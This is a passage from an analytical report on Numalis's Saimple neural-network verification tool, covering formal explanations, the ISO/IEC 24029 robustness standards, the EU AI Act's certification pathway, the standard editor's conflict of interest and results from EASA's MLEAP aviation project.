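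Some shortcuts don't appear in these maps. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this reveals patch-based shortcuts that conventional methods miss. Numalis did something similar when it examined the rocket dataset by hand.

Relevance can still help find faults, because a false alarm wastes only the experiment run to check it. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a fault that EASA and the company Daedalean give as an example of what explainability methods can identify. An aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape.

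Maps are also more informative when combined. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) divides images into named segments, such as a dog's eyes, and adds up each segment's influence over many images. The resulting tables reveal reliance on backgrounds or watermarks even where test accuracy hardly changes. A Saimple user could try the same with relevance maps from a whole validation dataset. Numalis's three studies each discuss only a few images, so they can't show how often an anomaly occurs.

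### Explanations with a guarantee

Dominance holds for a whole set of inputs, but Numalis states no comparable guarantee for relevance. The report it co-wrote for EASA is more cautious than its slides. It calls relevance a form of "local interpretation" and rates formal methods as suitable for it "in combination with empirical assessment", which here means expert judgement.

Other researchers have developed explanations that do come with a proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim as finding a subset of the inputs sufficient to keep the prediction unchanged. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that starts with all the pixels fixed at their original values and frees them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether the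 class can change while the free pixels vary within a permitted range. If it can't, the pixel stays free, and otherwise it is fixed again. The pixels still fixed at the end form the explanation, and they guarantee the decision for any values of the other pixels within that range.

In the small network, suppose the inputs may vary by up to 0.4. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees that A wins, because x2 can't rise above 0.9. Fixing x2 at 0.5 also guarantees it, because x1 can't fall below 0.6. Each input is a sufficient explanation by itself, and the procedure frees the first one it tries and returns the other. So a proven explanation isn't necessarily unique, and it can consist of x2 alone, even though x2 was blank in the relevance for A.

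Such proofs take a lot of computing time. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Boumazouza and colleagues needed 3,877 seconds per explanation with an exact solver alone. Adding faster checks and freeing pixels in batches cut this to 496 seconds, but the explanations still contained about 111 pixels on average. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, also describes scale as a significant problem, since each explanation takes many calls to a verifier.

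Abstract interpretation can reduce the computation needed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to discard irrelevant inputs without testing them one after another, and presents its method as the first of its kind to scale to large networks. *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) introduced an earlier method, EVA, whose output is closer to a relevance image. EVA estimates the importance of individual pixels by passing bounds through the network, and guarantees that it has searched an entire set of perturbations. Saimple already computes similar bounds, so Numalis could plausibly offer a similar guarantee, but a customer would need to see the formula for relevance to know whether it already does.

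## How Saimple's results are offered as evidence for certification

An inspector has to be able to check what a proof covers before the proof can help get a product approved. For this, Numalis relies on ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, published on 1 August 2023. ISO/IEC (2023) describe it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods.

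### What the standard covers

An assessment starts with the domain of use, the inputs and conditions a system is meant to handle. For a runway classifier, it might specify the camera, the altitude and the worst permitted blur. The engineer then chooses a property, checks it with a formal method and records the result. ISO/IEC list four properties, and the MLEAP report for EASA expresses each mathematically. In the table below, f is the model, x is an input from the domain of use, and x′ is any variant of x within distance δ.

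| Property | What has to hold | Matching function in Saimple |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | f(x′) = f(x), so the decision stays the same | Dominance |
| Sensitivity | The distance between f(x′) and f(x) is below a limit ε | Bounds on a numerical prediction |
| Relevance | The inputs, ranked by influence, come in an acceptable order | Relevance images |
| Reachability | Repeated decisions never lead to a forbidden state | Possible only with extra software around Saimple |

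Reachability applies to models that act repeatedly, such as one that steers a drone. Each decision changes the drone's position, which becomes part of the next input. Saimple analyses the network, so the user must supply a model of the surroundings and the loop that connects them to the network.

Two tools can follow the standard and still give different results. In the earlier example of forecasting a part's remaining life, the network would fail a requirement to stay within 300 hours of its original prediction if the tool used intervals, but pass if it used zonotopes.

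Covering the whole domain of use is harder. According to the EASA report, a stability criterion has to hold throughout that domain, not just on a set of examples such as a validation dataset. Saimple's proofs are local, so even a thousand of them would cover almost no new photographs.

Full coverage is realistic when a network has few inputs. In the same report, another tool, Nnenum, checked ten safety properties of the five-input networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each property covered a range of inputs. Seven held, and Nnenum found counterexamples to the other three.

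### Audit reports and repeat checks

Numalis lists report generation, a dashboard and requirements traceability among Saimple's documentation features. Traceability means a reader can follow a requirement to its evidence. If a customer requires a classifier to tolerate a certain amount of blur, for example, the record should link that requirement to the blur model, the delta, the images and the verdict for each image. Numalis does not seem to have published a sample audit report, so it is unclear how much of this the automatically generated report contains. An inspector would particularly want to see the inputs for which Saimple gave no guarantee.

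Numalis promised on an older page that Saimple "will be the very first tool to natively implement the standard". The standard was still in preparation then, so this is a statement of intent.

According to the same page, each validation has a timestamp, which lets engineers compare versions of a model. Numalis says they can also archive their analyses and rerun them to look for regressions, where a new version has lost a property that an earlier one had. The comparison is fair only if both versions perform the same task and the engineer uses the same domain and objective for both. The analyser and its settings should also stay the same, because delta max depends on them.

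Numalis's example of a camera classifier moved from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic is one case that calls for such a repeat check. In the most common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If the top class scores only 0.0003 above the next in the original model, rounding can erase the difference, so a proof for the 64-bit model doesn't automatically apply to the 16-bit version. EASA's report explains that the standard's deployment requirements also include checks on the target hardware.

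Numalis argues that an earlier analysis would have prevented the 3.9% drop in performance, because Saimple could not guarantee robustness at 16 bits. But an ordinary accuracy test of the 16-bit version would also have revealed the drop. The formal check is more useful for finding images that the 16-bit version still classifies correctly but with less tolerance for noise. Numalis later worked on a similar problem in RAHW, a 2023–2024 project on moving networks to specialised chips, but the project page gives no results.

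### From Article 15 to ISO/IEC 24029

Numalis presents Saimple as a way to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The article does not set a numerical threshold for robustness or specify a verification method. The European Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write harmonised standards that provide the technical detail.

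Under Article 40, which the European Commission cites in its request, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The presumption applies only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Only harmonised standards carry this presumption, according to the Commission, although European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them in full.

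ISO/IEC 24029 becomes relevant at this last step. Numalis expects a European standard called the Trustworthiness Framework to set the robustness requirements and to rely heavily on the 24029 series for the methods. This expectation is plausible, but an analysis that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity.

The European standards were late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in December 2025 that the drafting committee had a new delivery calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that Europe had so far adopted only one robustness standard, Part 1 of the 24029 series. Part 1 is a general overview of methods, and Saimple follows a different part. The paper criticises Part 1 as highly generic and doubts that the planned Part 3, on statistical methods,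 can supply enough detail for every context. It also objects that the series covers only neural networks. Saimple's analyses of decision trees and random forests therefore fall outside the series' stated scope.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. Manufacturers should check the current text of the Act before planning around these dates.

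Article 15 also matters less to Numalis's best-known customers than the company's marketing suggests. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include those in MBDA's missiles. For aircraft and trains, it leaves the detailed requirements largely to the laws of those sectors. Article 15 applies more directly to uses such as credit scoring.

Numalis sometimes overstates what Article 15 requires. Its current home page, *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset*, offers "the explainability reports required by Article 15", but that article doesn't mention explainability reports. Article 13 of the Act covers transparency towards the organisations that use a system.

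### Standards, catalogues and certificates

An engineer who follows a standard has used a recognised method, but the result can still be bad. For example, the network may be unstable at most of the inputs checked.

A catalogue listing is weaker evidence. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has a Numalis entry that describes Saimple as using techniques from ISO/IEC 24029-2 but shows no use cases. Saimple is also in the catalogue of Confiance.ai, a French research programme. These listings help buyers find the tool, but they don't show that anyone tested it. The integration with IBM's watsonx.governance is even harder to assess, because the public evidence for it seems to be the title of one Numalis slide. Even a working integration would only give customers another place to use Saimple's results.

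Certification requires an independent body to examine a particular system, organisation or person and attest that it meets set requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists testing, validation and certification as separate activities. A Saimple report can contribute to testing and validation. In another slide deck, Numalis promises to "enable certification", which is reasonable if it means supplying evidence, but the company does not seem to name any product that a regulator has approved based on a Saimple analysis. Numalis also advertises certification under AFNOR Spec 2401, but that certifies staff skills, not an AI model.

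### The standard's editor sells the tool

Arnault Ioualalen, the chief executive of Numalis, edits the whole ISO/IEC 24029 series and contributes to the European Trustworthiness Framework. Numalis uses this to sell Saimple. In its text for the World AI Cannes Festival, the company says Saimple helps meet the standard's requirements because Ioualalen is the standard's editor. In its exhibitor profile for Artefact's Adopt AI event, Numalis goes further and claims authorship of the series.

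There is a good case for such an editor, because few people understand both formal methods and neural networks, and someone who builds a verifier knows which requirements engineers can meet. Numalis describes the editor's job as helping experts from different countries reach consensus, so Ioualalen can't just write what suits him. The series also covers methods that competitors use, including exact solvers. People outside the company find the series useful too. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) screened 886 standards for GuardAI, an EU project on safety-critical AI, and picked Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study.

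An editor of a standard can influence which properties count as robustness, which is a concern in the case of relevance. According to the report for EASA, relevance appears in the ISO/IEC standards but not in EASA's own guidance, and Saimple is the only one of the ten verification tools surveyed that offers a formal analysis of it. A buyer who wants formal evidence for all four properties would therefore be steered towards Saimple. This gives Ioualalen's company an advantage, though it doesn't show that he included relevance for that reason, and explanations are a sensible thing to want.

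Numalis is also a partner in NoLeFa, a project that runs until 2026 and is preparing for EU facilities that will test AI under the AI Act. So the company helps write the standard, sells a tool for meeting it and advises on how to test compliance.

Outsiders can't easily check for such overlaps. The European Ombudsman describes a complaint about transparency in the drafting of the AI Act's standards, and reports that the Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The complaint concerns the whole process, not Numalis, whose role is public. The arrangement seems acceptable because Numalis discloses it, but the editor's position doesn't show that Saimple works well. Published results would be much better evidence, and most of those available come from an aviation project.

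### Saimple in the MLEAP project

The MLEAP project ran from 2022 to 2024 and looked for practical ways to meet EASA's guidance on machine learning. Numalis led the project's work on robustness. EASA published the final report with a disclaimer that the opinions are the contractors' and do not bind the agency.

The report gives some details that Numalis's own documents leave out. It states that Saimple uses several proprietary abstract domains, which are the shapes that enclose the possible values. It also describes an "abstract gradient", developed by Numalis with the European Space Agency, that covers a whole set of inputs instead of a single point. Saimple's relevance probably uses this gradient, but the report doesn't say so, and the work on it was still unpublished in 2024.

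The team used Saimple on four models:

| Model | Analysis | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny YOLOv3, detecting cars and pedestrians | Several images, with noise on 1% to 15% of each | 15 to 75 minutes per image; no stability rate |
| Heartbeat classifier with five classes | Whole dataset, at two noise levels | Over two thirds of one class unstable at the second level |
| YOLOv5, detecting dents in aircraft | 48 images containing 105 detections | All detections stable for changes of about one brightness step |
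| Wav2Vec, transcribing air traffic control speech | One recording, with noise throughout | Two words stable at every noise level tried |

The most useful finding came from the heartbeat study, where the team examined the unstable recordings and found several with wrong labels, including some that lacked a normal part of the heartbeat signal. An engineer could correct the labels and retrain the model. The report doesn't give the number of wrong labels, or compare Saimple with a simpler way of finding them, such as reviewing the recordings the classifier is least confident about.

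The dent detector is the best test of how Saimple handles large networks, since it has more than 21 million parameters. Each analysis took about 30 minutes. All 105 detections stayed stable under the smallest perturbation, but 44 of them were wrong.

For larger perturbations, the over-approximation was too great to give a meaningful result. One brightness step is far less than the change that different lighting or a slightly blurred lens would cause. The team ran ordinary tests of such changes, without Saimple, and the detector performed poorly under stronger blur and brightness. The formal analysis succeeded only for perturbations much smaller than the ones the detector handled poorly in those tests.

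The analysed network also differed from the original. To save computing time, the team replaced the original's activation function, SiLU, with the simpler LeakyReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network's average precision on dents visible only under a lamp was 14.6%, compared with 66.9% for the original. The blur and brightness tests used the original network, so the proofs and the tests apply to different models. This would be a serious problem for certification, because the evidence has to be about the model that will run.

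The speech experiment is interesting because Wav2Vec is a transformer, an architecture missing from Numalis's list of supported models. The report calls the experiment a world first for formal methods. But limited hardware stopped the team before it found the noise level at which the transcript would change, and the report says the relevance results can't yet be properly interpreted. The experiment shows that Saimple can process at least one transformer, but doesn't establish that it routinely supports them.

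EASA's report says Saimple and PyRAT scale best of the tools it surveyed, to networks of "over several dozen millions of parameters". Its authors, who included Numalis, graded the tools from their documentation and general knowledge, not by running them on the same problems. The dent detector also shows that processing a large network is different from proving something useful about it.

Loose bounds can be a problem for small networks too. In another MLEAP experiment, the team used a modified version of the academic tool ERAN on a classifier that detects craters in images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Using zonotopes, ERAN proved stability for 1,129 of 1,312 images when every pixel could change by one step, but for only 72 at two steps. A more precise shape raised these figures to 1,212 and 157. Results were much better for a single bright streak, like those radiation leaves on a space camera.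 ERAN proved stability for half of the images even when the pixels along the streak could take any value from black to white. An engineer who can describe a perturbation precisely and confine it to part of the input is much more likely to get a proof.

The results therefore qualify the more optimistic conclusion of ForMuLA, an April 2023 report by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. According to EASA, ForMuLA identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, still consider formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained model, but scalable only locally. The full report recommends statistical methods for checking the stability of the training process, and statistical or expert-designed tests for rare and extreme conditions.

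### Rail, defence and synthetic images

Numalis's other public projects add little evidence about how well Saimple works. In DetectAI, the SNCF project on railway signalling panels, Numalis also helped draft a method for validating neural networks. VALERIA, for MBDA, aimed to assess the robustness of defence models over their whole input domain, which would go beyond the local checks in MLEAP. Neither project's description mentions Saimple.

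The description of SimTAI, a 2022–2023 project, does name Saimple. Oktal SE generated synthetic images, and Numalis used Saimple to assess the robustness of a model trained on them and to help explain its decisions. Numalis's project page gives no results for any of the three projects. Confidentiality may explain this for the missile project, but it is a less obvious reason for withholding all results for railway signs or synthetic images.
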